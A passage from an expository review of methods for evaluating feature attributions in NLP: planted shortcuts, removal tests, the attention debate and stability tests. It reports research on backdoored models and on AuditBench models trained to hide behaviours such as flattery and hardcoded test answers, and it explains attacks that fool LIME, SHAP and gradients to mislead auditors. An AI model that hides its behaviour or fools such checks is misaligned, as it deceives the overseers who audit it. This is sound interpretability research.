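The check is weaker for the two-token shortcuts. In the token-in-context case, #0 or #1 indicates which label to give, while the other token indicates only whether the rule applies. The rule applies to every synthetic test text, so a model could label them all correctly while ignoring the context token. A faithful attribution method would then rank that token low, and the evaluator would wrongly penalize the method. The original texts with a single token added should discourage the model from ignoring the context token, but the reported accuracy figures cover only texts with the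 whole shortcut or none of it. An evaluator should also test the model on texts with just one of the tokens.

### Scoring a ranking

Bastings and colleagues use two scores. Precision at k is the share of the top k words that are planted, where k is the number of planted tokens in the text. Mean rank is how far down the ranking one has to go, on average, to find all of them. (The printed formula for mean rank subtracts the two sets of words in the wrong order, so evaluators should follow the description instead.)

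Here are three invented rankings of the words in "a #1 dull film with #0 poor songs", where k is 2:

| Method | Ranking | Precision at 2 | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | #1, #0, dull, poor, film, songs, with, a | 1.0 | 2 |
| B | #1, dull, #0, poor, film, songs, with, a | 0.5 | 3 |
| C | #1, dull, poor, film, songs, with, a, #0 | 0.5 | 8 |

Methods B and C have the same precision, but a developer reading B's ranking would soon reach the second token, while C puts it last. If B ranked both tokens at the top of a second text, its precision over the two texts would be 0.75 and its mean rank 2.5. The best possible mean rank is k, which is 2 here.

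### No method wins on both models

The datasets were SST2 (short sentences from film reviews), IMDB (reviews about ten times longer) and Toxicity (Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or not). Each cell in the next table gives the precision on these three datasets, in that order. Integrated gradients and LIME have several settings, so the table shows one of the better configurations for each model.

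| Model and method | Single token | Token in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, gradient (L2 norm) | 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 | 0.99, 0.87, 0.99 | 1.00, 0.96, 1.00 |
| BERT, gradient times input | 0.29, 0.59, 0.41 | 0.58, 0.35, 0.43 | 0.31, 0.50, 0.47 |
| BERT, integrated gradients | 0.71, 0.99, 0.70 | 0.58, 0.64, 0.50 | 0.71, 0.61, 0.47 |
| BERT, LIME | 0.98, 0.99, 1.00 | 0.88, 0.77, 0.59 | 0.77, 0.71, 0.78 |
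| LSTM, gradient (L2 norm) | 0.95, 1.00, 0.37 | 0.50, 0.50, 0.54 | 0.51, 0.52, 0.56 |
| LSTM, gradient times input | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 | 0.76, 0.35, 0.68 | 0.92, 0.81, 0.88 |
| LSTM, integrated gradients | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 | 0.72, 0.67, 0.95 | 0.83, 0.79, 0.95 |
| LSTM, LIME | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 | 0.84, 0.66, 0.85 | 0.85, 0.80, 0.66 |

On BERT, the L2 norm (the gradient's length) scored at least 0.99 in seven of the nine settings, and its lowest score was 0.87. On the LSTM, it scored about 0.5 on all six two-token shortcuts, the score a method would get if it always found one token and missed the other. On SST2, its mean rank for the ordered pair was 15, hardly better than the 17 for random scores.

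Gradient times input did the opposite: it found every single-token shortcut on the LSTM, but its precision on BERT was between 0.29 and 0.59. Bastings and colleagues suggest that BERT's gradients may be less noisy because its layers have connections that carry information past them unchanged, but they didn't test this.

Success on a single-token shortcut didn't predict success on a two-token one. For the LSTM on IMDB, gradient times input scored 1.00 on the single-token shortcut but 0.35 on the two-token "token in context" shortcut. On the latter, its mean rank was 212, worse than the 161 for random scores. A developer worried about patterns like "3 out of 10" should therefore plant a shortcut with several tokens.

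The gradient did well on BERT, but in Zhou and Shah's removal tests on RoBERTa, a similar model, only random scores did worse. The models and texts differed, and the tests also measure different things. A planted token is a single overwhelming cue, whereas an ordinary review contains many weaker cues, some of which count against the prediction. A method can be good at finding planted tokens but poor at ranking these weaker cues.

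### Settings that change the verdict

Each word has a gradient with as many numbers as the word's vector, and the evaluator has to turn these into a single score. Averaging them can rank a planted token below an ordinary word even when the L2 norm ranks it above. Suppose the vectors have two numbers, and the gradient is (0.5, −0.9) for a planted token and (0.1, 0.1) for an ordinary word. The planted token then has the higher norm (1.03 versus 0.14) but the lower average (−0.2 versus 0.1).

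Averaging lowered the gradient's precision on BERT from 0.87–1.00 to 0.34–0.46, so an evaluator who tried only the average would have dismissed the best method in the experiment.

Averaging seems to have failed because of the signs. On SST2, one version of the averaged gradient ranked the single planted token first in 41% of texts, yet the token's mean rank was 12. In the other 59% it must have ranked about 20th on average, which is close to last in texts of about 20 tokens. The token apparently tended to get an extreme score, but often with the wrong sign. Averaging wasn't always worse than the norm, though. On the LSTM's single-token shortcut in Toxicity, it reached 0.59 and the norm reached 0.37.

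Bastings and colleagues use this to explain why Pezeshkpour and colleagues, who averaged scores on BERT, found single planted tokens in SST2 only 12% to 13% of the time. Averaging probably contributed, but it can't be the whole explanation, since Bastings and colleagues got 41% to 43% with averaged gradients on the same dataset.

The precision of integrated gradients depended heavily on the baseline used to represent missing words. For BERT's single-token shortcut on IMDB, precision was 0.59 with zero vectors, 0.99 with mask tokens and 0.28 with padding. On SST2, padding was best, at 0.79. Precision also depended on whether the method explained the model's probability or its logit, the raw score converted into that probability. With mask tokens as the baseline, switching from the logit to the probability lowered precision on Toxicity's single-token shortcut from 0.70 to 0.28.

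Dividing the path into 1,000 steps instead of 100 made little difference, although extra steps had improved results on Liu and colleagues' erasure metric. A more accurate estimate doesn't help if the baseline represents missing words poorly.

On BERT's single-token shortcut in Toxicity, LIME's precision rose from 0.67 with 100 altered copies to 0.98 with 1,000, but only slightly further, to 1.00, with 3,000. Precision also depended on how LIME replaced missing words. On SST2's token-in-context shortcut, it was 0.88 with the token for unknown words, 0.62 with the mask token and 0.63 when LIME deleted the words. Bastings and colleagues suspect this is because BERT's training for the task included the unknown-word token but not the mask token. That explanation fits the argument of Hase and colleagues that a model's response to a token it wasn't trained on is partly arbitrary.

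More recent work finds similar sensitivity in methods that explain an output by tracing it to training examples. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) tests these methods on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a planted backdoor, a behaviour that appears only under certain conditions. It measures the area under the precision-recall curve, where higher is better and random scores got 0.105. A method that compares gradients got 0.095 when it explained the loss on the whole response and 0.296 when it explained the margin between answers. A result for "the gradient method" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which quantity the method explained.

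### Whether the planted evidence is realistic

Real shortcuts are usually ordinary words that predict the label with some exceptions, so an invented token that always predicts it makes a clean but less realistic test. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) instead planted the names of real actors in IMDB reviews. One actor appeared only in positive training reviews and another only in negative ones. They trained GPT-2, a small language model, to classify the reviews, then swapped the names in test reviews and measured the change in accuracy.

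A few planted examples were enough to mislead the model. When the planted names appeared in 0.3% of the training reviews, the "bad" actor's name lowered accuracy on positive reviews from 84% to 54%, and the "good" actor's name lowered accuracy on negative reviews from 70% to 33%. When 1% of the training reviews contained a planted name, the model got every review with a misleading name wrong. Even a name that appeared in 0.1% of reviews and matched the expected label 80% of the time lowered accuracy by 4 percentage points.

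Weaker shortcuts are more realistic, but they make it less certain what a correct explanation should show. At 0.3%, the model still classified more than half of the positive reviews correctly despite the "bad" actor's name, so not every explanation should be expected to rank the name first. Eshuijs and colleagues instead checked whether each method gave the planted name a score larger in magnitude than that of a random name in the same position. Ignoring the sign avoids the problem of wrong signs, but the test then can't detect when a method gets the direction of a word's influence wrong.

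LIME and a new method, Head-based Token Attribution, separated the planted names from random ones better than integrated gradients did. The new method also left a wider gap than LIME between the two sets of scores, which makes it easier to choose a cut-off. However, Eshuijs and colleagues designed it after studying how this type of model processed these shortcuts, and they acknowledge that it may not work on others.

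An evaluator could also vary the shortcut's strength and check whether the scores change with it. *Navigating the Shortcut Maze* (2024) does this with SHAP on Yelp reviews of restaurants and businesses, and finds that weaker shortcuts get smaller scores. This check complements precision at k, which measures only whether the planted word is near the top.

Bastings and colleagues' results come from one training run per setting, on English texts with two possible labels. On BERT, the norm beat the average in all nine combinations of dataset and shortcut, each with its own trained model, so this advantage is unlikely to be due to chance. Smaller differences, or a low score in a single setting, might not recur in another run. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* shows how large the variation can be, with one method averaging 0.258 and a spread of plus or minus 0.235.

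Instead of relying on training to produce a shortcut, researchers can compile a simple program directly into a model's weights, so that the model carries out exactly that program. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a review of research on the internal workings of neural networks, describes this method. It makes the correct explanation more certain, but Bastings and colleagues object that results from such artificial models may not apply to real ones. Their own protocol uses an ordinary model and real text, but requires researchers to check what the model learned. Haufe and colleagues point out that no benchmark with known answers can cover every real situation, so passing one is only partial validation.

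### Finding a shortcut that nobody has named

Precision at k measures how well a method ranks planted words in texts that contain them. A developer who doesn't know about the shortcut must first come across such a text, and then recognise the highlighted word as a problem. If 0.3% of reviews contain a misleading name, as in the training data for the GPT-2 classifier, a developer who looks at explanations for 100 random reviews has only a 26% chance of seeing at least one.

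In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied this problem with images. They trained classifiers on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs, planting a text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in the images of one class. To check whether a model relied on the planted feature, they added it to images that the model had put in another class. They counted the model as relying on the feature if more than 85% of these images switched to the class it was planted in. They also trained normal models, for which the rate was below 10%.

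Four attribution methods usually highlighted the tag when the image contained it and the model relied on it, but all four did poorly on the blur. They also highlighted the tag when the model ignored it. Adebayo and colleagues scored each explanation by its similarity to a perfect one that highlighted only the tag, with 1 meaning identical. On dog photographs, the plain gradient scored 0.71 for the model that used the tag and 0.76 for the normal model. A developer who saw the second explanation would have looked for a fault that the normal model didn't have.

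Bastings and colleagues' scores don't measure false alarms, because they come only from models that use the shortcut. But the protocol also produces a model trained without the shortcut, so an evaluator can easily run the attribution methods on both. If a method ranks the token #1 first even in a model whose output doesn't change when that token is removed, the method is probably reacting to how unusual the token is.

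Adebayo and colleagues also recruited 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. The participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Only some of them received a warning about possible shortcuts. These are the median ratings for a classifier that relied on one:

| Explanation | Without a warning | With a warning |
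|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| Attribution (SmoothGrad) | 3 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores (TCAV) | 3 | 2 |

Explanations made people more cautious, but only the TCAV group clearly rejected the faulty classifier, and only when warned. TCAV measures how much the output depends on a concept the user specifies, so the user must already suspect the shortcut to test for it.

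*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion and argues that some explanations may reveal unknown shortcuts. Its evaluation compares explanations from models that rely on a shortcut with explanations from models that don't. This can show that an explanation contains information about the shortcut, but a developer with a single suspect model has no model without the shortcut for comparison.

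Adebayo and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply beyond images. A planted word is more like their tag than their blur, since a reader can see it. But people examining text models may also not know what to look for, so high precision on a known shortcut is necessary but not sufficient for this use.

### Planted behaviours in large language models

Researchers now also plant whole behaviours in large language models. *Self-Interpretability* (2025) describes training GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make choices using known weights for different attributes, then asking them what weights they used. Their answers correlated meaningfully with the weights behind their choices. The original models, used as a control, gave answers with correlations of only 0.10 and −0.01 with the trained models' weights, so the trained models weren't just guessing from general knowledge.

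A planted behaviour can also show that a feature with a high attribution score doesn't necessarily control the output. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examines backdoors that make a model answer in French. It scores the model's internal features by gradient times activation, which estimates the effect of removing each one and takes little compute. In the late layers, a feature can score highly because it helps produce French words, even though changing it doesn't control the backdoor. In one run, three such features were among the top twenty on 92%, 92% and 68% of prompts. The paper therefore treats the scores as supporting evidence and uses interventions to test control.

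In both of these experiments, the researchers knew what to look for. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is the strongest recent test of finding something unknown. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests. Half of the models learned from example conversations and half from documents describing the behaviour. Because the models often disclosed their behaviour when asked, they were then trained not to, using two methods of different strength. The team verified that every model still showed its behaviour more than the original Llama did.

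The investigator, an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, wasn't told the behaviour. It could chat with the model and, in most conditions, use one other tool. At the end of each run it made ten guesses, and it succeeded if a language model judged that any of them matched the behaviour. The researchers ran it 16 times for each combination of model and tool.

With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which didn't look inside the model, raised this to 58.0% by generating varied openings for raw text and having the model continue them. Tools that looked inside the model helped less. Sparse autoencoders, which break down a model's internal activity into features that people can label, made little difference overall. On models with the stronger training against confession, the internal tools made the agent slightly worse on average.

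This test measures usefulness, so a poor result doesn't show that a tool's output was false. For a model that cheated on programming tasks by hardcoding the answers to test cases, the autoencoder found features related to the input and output formats of programming problems. The agent then asked generic questions about coding and missed the behaviour. In another case, the autoencoder led the agent to ask about AI regulation, which raised the success rate from 1 run in 16 to 8 in 16. The text-continuation tool reached 15 in 16 on the same model.

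The success rate also depended on how the researchers planted the behaviour. The average across tools was 51.3% for models trained on documents with the weaker training against confession, and 22.2% for models trained on conversations with the stronger training. On the harder models, no tool improved on chat alone by more than 2.1 percentage points. Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing tools on models trained in several ways, because nobody knows which way produces models most like those with naturally occurring faults. They also warn that training a model on one narrow behaviour may leave unusually clear traces, so even their harder models may be easier to audit than a model whose fault arose in ordinary training.

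## What a counterexample can and cannot show

Removal tests and planted shortcuts measure how well an attribution method works over many texts. Many researchers have instead tried to refute a method with counterexamples, in which the model's output stays the same but the explanation changes. Suppose a classifier is 95% confident that a review is positive, and remains so after someone replaces "film" with "movie". If the top-ranked word changes from "superb" to "movie", the attribution method may be unreliable, or the model may have relied on different words in the two versions. The model's output doesn't show which is true.

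### Two assumptions behind the tests

Jacovi and Goldberg found that tests of this kind rest on one of two assumptions:

- **The model assumption:** two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way.
- **The prediction assumption:** a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar.

Because of the "if and only if", each assumption works in both directions and licenses two tests:

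| Assumption | When the outputs match | When the outputs differ |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The two models should get the same explanation | The two models should get different explanations |
| Prediction | The two inputs should get similar explanations | The two inputs should get different explanations |

Most published counterexamples are failures of the tests in the middle column. Jacovi and Goldberg don't defend either assumption and leave the question of validity to later work.

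The model assumption is hard to believe as it stands. Suppose every review in a test set contains a star rating and some prose, and the two always agree. One classifier uses only the rating and another uses only the prose. They make the same predictions on the whole test set, so the assumption requires their explanations to match, but a faithful method would highlight different words for each. A five-star review with scathing prose would separate the classifiers, but the test set doesn't contain one. Even two models that made the same predictions on every possible text could compute them differently.

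The same assumption underlies fidelity, a measure for explanations that can make decisions themselves, such as a small decision tree that imitates a neural network. Fidelity is the share of cases in which the tree and the network make the same decision. Low fidelity shows that the tree misdescribes the network, but even a tree with high fidelity may reach its decisions for different reasons.

The prediction assumption compares one model with itself, which is safer, but someone has to decide which inputs count as similar. Jacovi and Goldberg note that such tests are difficult to apply to language, because text can only change by whole words or characters, while an image can change imperceptibly in every pixel. They also point out that the assumption is better suited to disproof than to proof, because a few failures are enough to refute a method, but confirming it would mean checking a huge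 number of inputs.

### Changing the attention weights

The best-known counterexamples concern attention weights. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, mainly studied LSTMs that read a text in both directions and produce a vector for each position. The model gives each position an attention weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and bases its prediction on the weighted average of the vectors. For a classifier with two labels, the calculation comes down to

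probability = σ(α₁s₁ + α₂s₂ + … + αₙsₙ)

where α is the attention weight at each position, s is the evidence for the positive label in that position's vector, and σ converts the total into a probability.

Jain and Wallace first compared the attention weights with gradient and leave-one-out scores. On IMDB film reviews, the average rank correlation was about 0.44 with the gradient and 0.34 with leave-one-out. In a simpler model whose vectors don't mix information from neighbouring words, the correlation with the gradient rose to about 0.67. That fits the explanation that a weight on a position isn't a weight on the word there.

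They then kept the vectors fixed and changed only the weights. In one experiment, they shuffled the weights 100 times for each text and recorded the median change in the output. The change was often small, even for texts where a single position had most of the attention. In another experiment, they searched for the weights that differed most from the originals while changing the output by no more than 0.01. For a large share of texts, they found weights that differed from the originals by nearly the maximum possible amount.

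One of their examples is a negative film review that contains the phrase "what a waste of time". The original weights emphasise "waste", and the alternative weights emphasise "was". Both give a probability of 0.01 that the review is positive.

The formula shows two ways this can happen. Suppose a text has three positions, and the evidence is −4.5, −4.6 and −4.7. Any set of attention weights gives a probability between 0.009 and 0.011, because the evidence is nearly the same at every position. This is plausible in an LSTM, where each vector can contain information from the whole text. Suppose instead that the evidence is 2, 0 and 1. Splitting the attention equally between the first two positions gives a total of 1, and so does putting all of it on the third. The probability is 0.73 in both cases, even though no position receives attention in both.

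The consistent exception was hospital records of patients that the model identified as diabetic, where changing the weights did change the prediction. Jain and Wallace suggest that a few words in these records, presumably ones that mention the disease, are very strong evidence, and that the prediction changes sharply when the model gives them too little attention.

These experiments intervene on a single model, so they don't depend on the model assumption. They show that in many texts the prediction didn't depend on how the model distributed its attention, given the vectors it had already computed. For such a text, a heatmap that highlights "waste" correctly shows that the word received a large weight, but a reader would be wrong to conclude that the model called the review negative because of that weight.

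The alternative weights don't show that the word "waste" was unimportant. The word may have influenced the vectors at every other position, so deleting it could change the prediction even though moving attention away from it doesn't. Jain and Wallace also acknowledge that the model's attention component might be unlikely to produce the alternative weights, and that a prediction may have several good explanations.

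### Training a model with different attention

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) centre their reply, *Attention is not not Explanation*, on that possibility. They accept the weak correlations with other scores but dispute the experiments that changed the weights. The component that computes the weights was trained together with the rest of the model. Jain and Wallace bypassed that component and chose new weights separately for each text, so they never showed that any model would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter aren't surprised that the search succeeded, because an IMDB review has 179 tokens on average and the search had only one number to match.

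Wiegreffe and Pinter argue that attention provides *an* explanation, not *the* explanation, so finding a second one doesn't refute the first. They say this answers Jain and Wallace's objection if an explanation only has to be a plausible account of the decision. But they concede that if the weights are meant to show which inputs were responsible for the output, Jain and Wallace's demand for a unique explanation makes sense.

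Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests. The simplest gives every position equal attention weight and retrains the model. If the model performs just as well, the learned attention weights didn't contribute much to its performance, and there is little point in interpreting them. On two news datasets, performance fell by less than 0.01, so they excluded those datasets from the debate.

Their second test measured how much attention weights vary by chance, by comparing eight models that differed only in their random starting values. On short film-review sentences, the weights were similar across models. On hospital records of patients without diabetes, they varied widely, which makes the alternative weights that Jain and Wallace found there less remarkable. But if retraining the same model changes the heatmap but not the predictions, a developer shouldn't read much into any one heatmap.

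The third test checks whether the weights contain useful information about words. Wiegreffe and Pinter replaced the LSTM with a simple network that processes each word separately, then combined the results using weights from various sources. The scores are F1, which combines the share of positive cases a model finds with the share of its positive answers that are right. A perfect score is 1.

| Model and source of weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Film-review sentences | IMDB |
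|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, learned weights | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| LSTM, equal weights | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| Simple network, equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Simple network, its own learned weights | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Simple network, weights from the LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Simple network, weights from the adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

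The LSTM's weights worked better than any the simple network learned for itself, so they aren't arbitrary, but this doesn't show that they are faithful. The test measures whether the weights help a different model get the right answers, which depends on the gold labels and on what that model can use. The LSTM also processed the whole text before setting its weights, so it could in principle have given more weight to positive words in reviews it had already classified as positive.

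The adversary in the last row comes from the fourth test. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a complete second model to match the first one's predictions while making its attention as different as possible. For each text, training minimised

(difference in predictions) − λ × (difference in attention)

where a larger λ puts more pressure on the attention to differ. The next table compares the resulting models with models trained only to match the predictions. The distance between two sets of attention weights can be at most about 0.69.

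| Dataset | Distance, trained only to match | Distance, trained to differ | Average change in prediction, trained to differ | F1, trained to differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.098 | 0.409 | 0.015 | 0.775 |
| Anaemia | 0.056 | 0.481 | 0.017 | 0.942 |
| Film-review sentences | 0.075 | 0.514 | 0.036 | 0.823 |
| IMDB | 0.043 | 0.405 | 0.014 | 0.906 |

Some models have quite different attention but make nearly the same predictions. Wiegreffe and Pinter say this should make anyone looking for a single faithful explanation in the attention weights cautious. They also found that Jain and Wallace had considerably exaggerated how freely attention can vary, because a complete model can't change its attention as much while keeping its predictions as close. In the phrase "brilliant and moving performances by tom and peter finch", Jain and Wallace's method put all the weight on one arbitrary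 word, while Wiegreffe and Pinter's trained adversary still spread it over several.

Their full results are less favourable to attention than that suggests. With more pressure to differ, the IMDB adversary reached a distance of 0.615, while its predictions changed by only 0.022 on average and its F1 was 0.905. But the simple network scored only 0.700 with the adversary's weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter take this low score as evidence that those weights aren't a genuine alternative to the originals. It also shows that an LSTM can classify well even when its attention weights are a poor guide to the useful words, so good performance doesn't guarantee good weights. The diagnostic used only these more extreme adversaries, not the milder ones in the second table.

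Jain and Wallace's counterexamples keep the same model but give it attention weights it might never produce. Wiegreffe and Pinter found weights that a real model does produce, but it was a different model from the original. Each model's heatmap could be faithful to that model, so the difference between the heatmaps counts against attention as an explanation only if one accepts the model assumption.

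### What remains of the dispute

*Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024), one of several later papers to review the argument, concludes that the debate neither proved nor disproved that attention is interpretable. This is partly because the two sides were testing different claims. Evidence on whether the output depends on the weights doesn't settle whether the weights point to useful words.

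Researchers could test whether highly weighted words affect the output by removing them. *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) describes such a test by Serrano and Smith, who removed words in order of importance and measured how soon the decision changed. Rankings that combined the attention weight with its gradient did better than rankings based on the weight alone. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) repeats the argument that attention is *an* explanation, but also checks how predictions change without the sentences that received the most attention. This check provides stronger support than the argument, which only removes an objection.

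Another response came from Bastings and Filippova, cited in *Order in the Court* (2021), who asked why anyone needs attention weights to be faithful when methods designed to measure the importance of inputs already exist. The counterexamples were still useful, even though they didn't settle the general question. *Order in the Court* credits Jain and Wallace's critique with inspiring several attempts to improve attention, including guiding the weights during training and using mechanisms that concentrate them on fewer words.

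### When similar texts get different explanations

Stability tests apply the prediction assumption to pairs of texts. An evaluator changes a few words without changing the meaning, checks that the prediction stays the same, and compares the two explanations. In ExplainFooler, a stability test described by Ju and colleagues, Sinha and colleagues searched for changes that disturb the explanations from LIME and integrated gradients. Changing fewer than 10% of the words on average lowered the rank correlation between the explanations by more than 20%, and Sinha and colleagues concluded that both methods are fragile.

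Ju and colleagues call this the third logic trap in evaluating attribution scores. The explanation may have changed because the model's reasoning changed, in which case a faithful method should reflect the difference. Neural networks often react strongly to changes that people barely notice, and an unchanged label is weak evidence that the reasoning stayed the same. With two possible labels, even random reasoning would give the same answer half the time.

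To test whether this happens, Ju and colleagues needed to detect a change in reasoning without using an attribution method. They used a select-predict model, whose selected words show what evidence the classifier received. On the film-review sentences in SST-2, the model selected 20% of the words and classified 85.6% of the sentences correctly. They replaced words with close synonyms, kept only versions with the same prediction, and searched for the version whose selected words overlapped least with the original selection. When measuring overlap, they counted a synonym as the same word.

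With 10% of the words replaced, 31.8% of the sentences had a version for which the classifier gave the same answer but which shared no selected word with the original. With 20% replaced, the figure was 50.5%.

The same thing happened to a lesser extent on MNLI, where the model predicts whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The model selected 40% of the words there. Ju and colleagues measured the overlap between selections on a scale from 0 to 1. With 10% of the words replaced, the overlap averaged 0.43 and 0.52 on the two parts of the dataset, compared with 0.32 on SST-2.

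The experiment shows that a model can keep its answer while changing the evidence it uses, but not how often an ordinary classifier does so. The selector kept only about four words per SST-2 sentence, and it had to include or exclude each word completely, so a small change inside the selector could replace the whole selection. An ordinary BERT classifier uses every word to some degree and might change more gradually. Ju and colleagues also searched for the worst version of each sentence, so their percentages don't describe a typical rewording.

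Ju and colleagues note that similar word selections wouldn't guarantee similar reasoning. Different selections may not imply different reasoning either, since a selector can determine the answer on one basis and choose which words to pass on using another. Different selections prove that the classifying half of the model received different evidence, but the selecting half may have worked in much the same way both times.

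To reduce the problem, Ju and colleagues suggest training the model to resist small changes in wording, or excluding low-confidence predictions, where the reasoning is more likely to be erratic. Extra training, like ROAR, means testing a different model. Excluding uncertain predictions avoids that but leaves out the cases where users may most want an explanation.

An evaluator can also investigate a counterexample after finding it. Suppose the top word was "superb" in the original review and "movie" in the reworded one, with a probability of 0.95 for both. The evaluator deletes each word from the reworded review:

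| What happened | Probability without "superb" | Probability without "movie" |
|---|---|---|
| The model changed what it relies on | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| The attribution method went wrong | 0.55 | 0.94 |

This brings back the difficulties of removal tests, but it at least lets the evaluator distinguish the two possibilities. LIME makes its altered copies at random, so the evaluator should first run it several times on the same text. Any change between those runs must come from LIME, because the model and the text are the same.

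Stability can still be worth measuring for its own sake. A person who receives contradictory explanations for two nearly identical applications has reason to complain, whether the model or the explanation method is at fault. In *On the Sensitivity and Stability of Model Interpretations in NLP*, Yin, Shi and colleagues (2021) proposed stability as one of two criteria to use alongside removal tests, and found that conclusions about faithfulness can vary substantially with the criterion.

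### Models built to mislead

Some researchers produce counterexamples by building a model whose explanations are misleading. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) exploited how both methods alter the input. As Ju and colleagues describe it, the attack adds a detector that sends altered inputs to a decoy and ordinary inputs to the real model. A user who runs LIME gets the real model's prediction and an explanation based almost entirely on the decoy. Hsia and colleagues later used a similar setup to inflate comprehensiveness scores.

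In *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*, Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020) attacked gradient methods by merging a second network into the model's layers. The second network barely affects the predictions, but its gradients are so large that they overwhelm the original ones. This let them make the gradients highlight only words such as "the" and "of" in text classification, question answering and judging whether one sentence follows from another.

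A function's slope can be large even when its value hardly changes. For example, 0.001 × sin(1,000,000x) stays within 0.001 of zero, but its slope reaches 1,000. Adding it to a model's output would leave the predictions almost unchanged but make the gradient useless as a guide to which inputs matter.

The altered model's output does change sharply with tiny shifts in the vector for "the", so the gradient is correct under the small-shift definition of importance, though not under the erasure definition. LIME similarly describes correctly how the wrapped model responds to altered texts, but this does not show that the model responds to ordinary texts the same way.

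Ju and colleagues reply that these attacks only work if people use attribution methods without looking at the model. They argue that a neural network's calculations are complicated, which makes it hard to understand, but can still be inspected, and that someone who knows the model's structure won't be fooled. This is a good answer for developers who explain their own models, but it is less useful to an outside auditor, since a company may let the auditor submit inputs but not see the code.

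The reply works better against Wang and colleagues, because anyone who can calculate a model's gradients usually has access to its internals too. The auditor would still have to find a second network hidden inside the layers of the first.

Neither attack shows that ordinary training produces models like these. A developer who hasn't manipulated the model can still use gradients or LIME if those methods pass other tests, but an auditor who suspects the developer is hiding something can't rely on them alone.

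### Adversarial sensitivity

In *Faithfulness and the Notion of Adversarial Sensitivity in NLP Explanations*, Manna and Sett (2024) reverse the stability test. They look for a small change to the text that changes the prediction, and expect the explanation to change too. This avoids the third logic trap, because a model that gives different answers to two texts must have processed them differently.

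They attacked BERT and a smaller version of it in three ways: replacing words with synonyms, altering characters, and changing details such as names and numbers. They kept an altered text only if the model gave its new answer with at least 70% confidence. They then measured the distance between the explanations of the original and altered texts:

distance = 1 − (rank correlation + 1) / 2

The distance is 0 when the two rankings are identical and 1 when one is the reverse of the other. Adversarial sensitivity is the average distance over all the pairs, and Manna and Sett count higher as better. These are their results for BERT, with the three attacks in the order above:

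| Method | SST-2 | AG News | Comprehensiveness on SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.74, 0.75, 0.86 | 0.64, 0.54, 0.68 | 0.68 |
| SHAP | 0.71, 0.70, 0.84 | 0.62, 0.52, 0.67 | 0.61 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.76, 0.76, 0.85 | 0.56, 0.52, 0.56 | 0.54 |
| Gradient times input | 0.66, 0.67, 0.86 | 0.62, 0.54, 0.67 | 0.22 |
| Integrated gradients, no multiplication | 0.53, 0.55, 0.52 | 0.51, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.19 |
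| Gradient | 0.17, 0.18, 0.04 | 0.23, 0.34, 0.14 | 0.36 |

Manna and Sett conclude that the plain gradient isn't sensitive enough, and they recommend the test as a necessary but not sufficient condition for faithfulness. But a method that assigned random scores would pass. Two unrelated rankings have a correlation of about 0, which gives a distance of 0.5, so random scores would beat the plain gradient in every one of Manna and Sett's experiments, where the gradient's distances ranged from 0.04 to 0.34. Bastings and colleagues tested the same kind of gradient score on BERT and found that it identified nearly every planted token.

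The high scores may also have an innocent cause. Each explanation concerns the class the model predicted, and that class has changed. Suppose LIME scores three words that both versions of a review contain, and the model's use of them hardly changes:

| Word | Score for "positive", original | Score for "positive", altered | Score for "negative", altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| superb | 0.50 | 0.45 | −0.45 |
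| plot | 0.10 | 0.10 | −0.10 |
| weak | −0.30 | −0.50 | 0.50 |

The two columns for "positive" rank the words in the same order. But the model labels the altered review "negative", so the test compares the first column with the last, where the order is reversed. The distance is 1, the best possible result, even though the words have kept nearly the same influence. A gradient score based on length has no sign, so swapping two classes wouldn't reverse its ranking.

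If this is what happened, signed methods should lose some of their advantage when there are more than two classes, because the new class is no longer the exact opposite of the old one. On AG News, which has several classes, every method except the plain gradient did worse than on SST-2, and the plain gradient mostly did better. That doesn't prove that this is what happened, but an evaluator could easily check by explaining the same class in both texts.

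The assumption also doesn't specify how much an explanation should change. A prediction can flip because one word has become slightly more influential, and a faithful explanation would then change only slightly. A distance of zero between the two explanations would be suspicious if the model had clearly changed what it relied on, but a distance of 0.8 isn't necessarily better than 0.3.

A more modest use of this reasoning is to show what an explanation leaves out. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studies language models that are told not to use a certain word. In cases where the model was otherwise very likely to use the word, the average share of attention on its mention was 0.011 when the instruction failed and 0.012 when it worked. The share on "Do not" was 0.006 either way. Average attention at the point of decision therefore can't explain why the instruction sometimes failed. The average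 could still hide a difference in one part of the model, and the paper treats attention as showing where the model routes information, not whether it uses that information.

### Degrees of faithfulness

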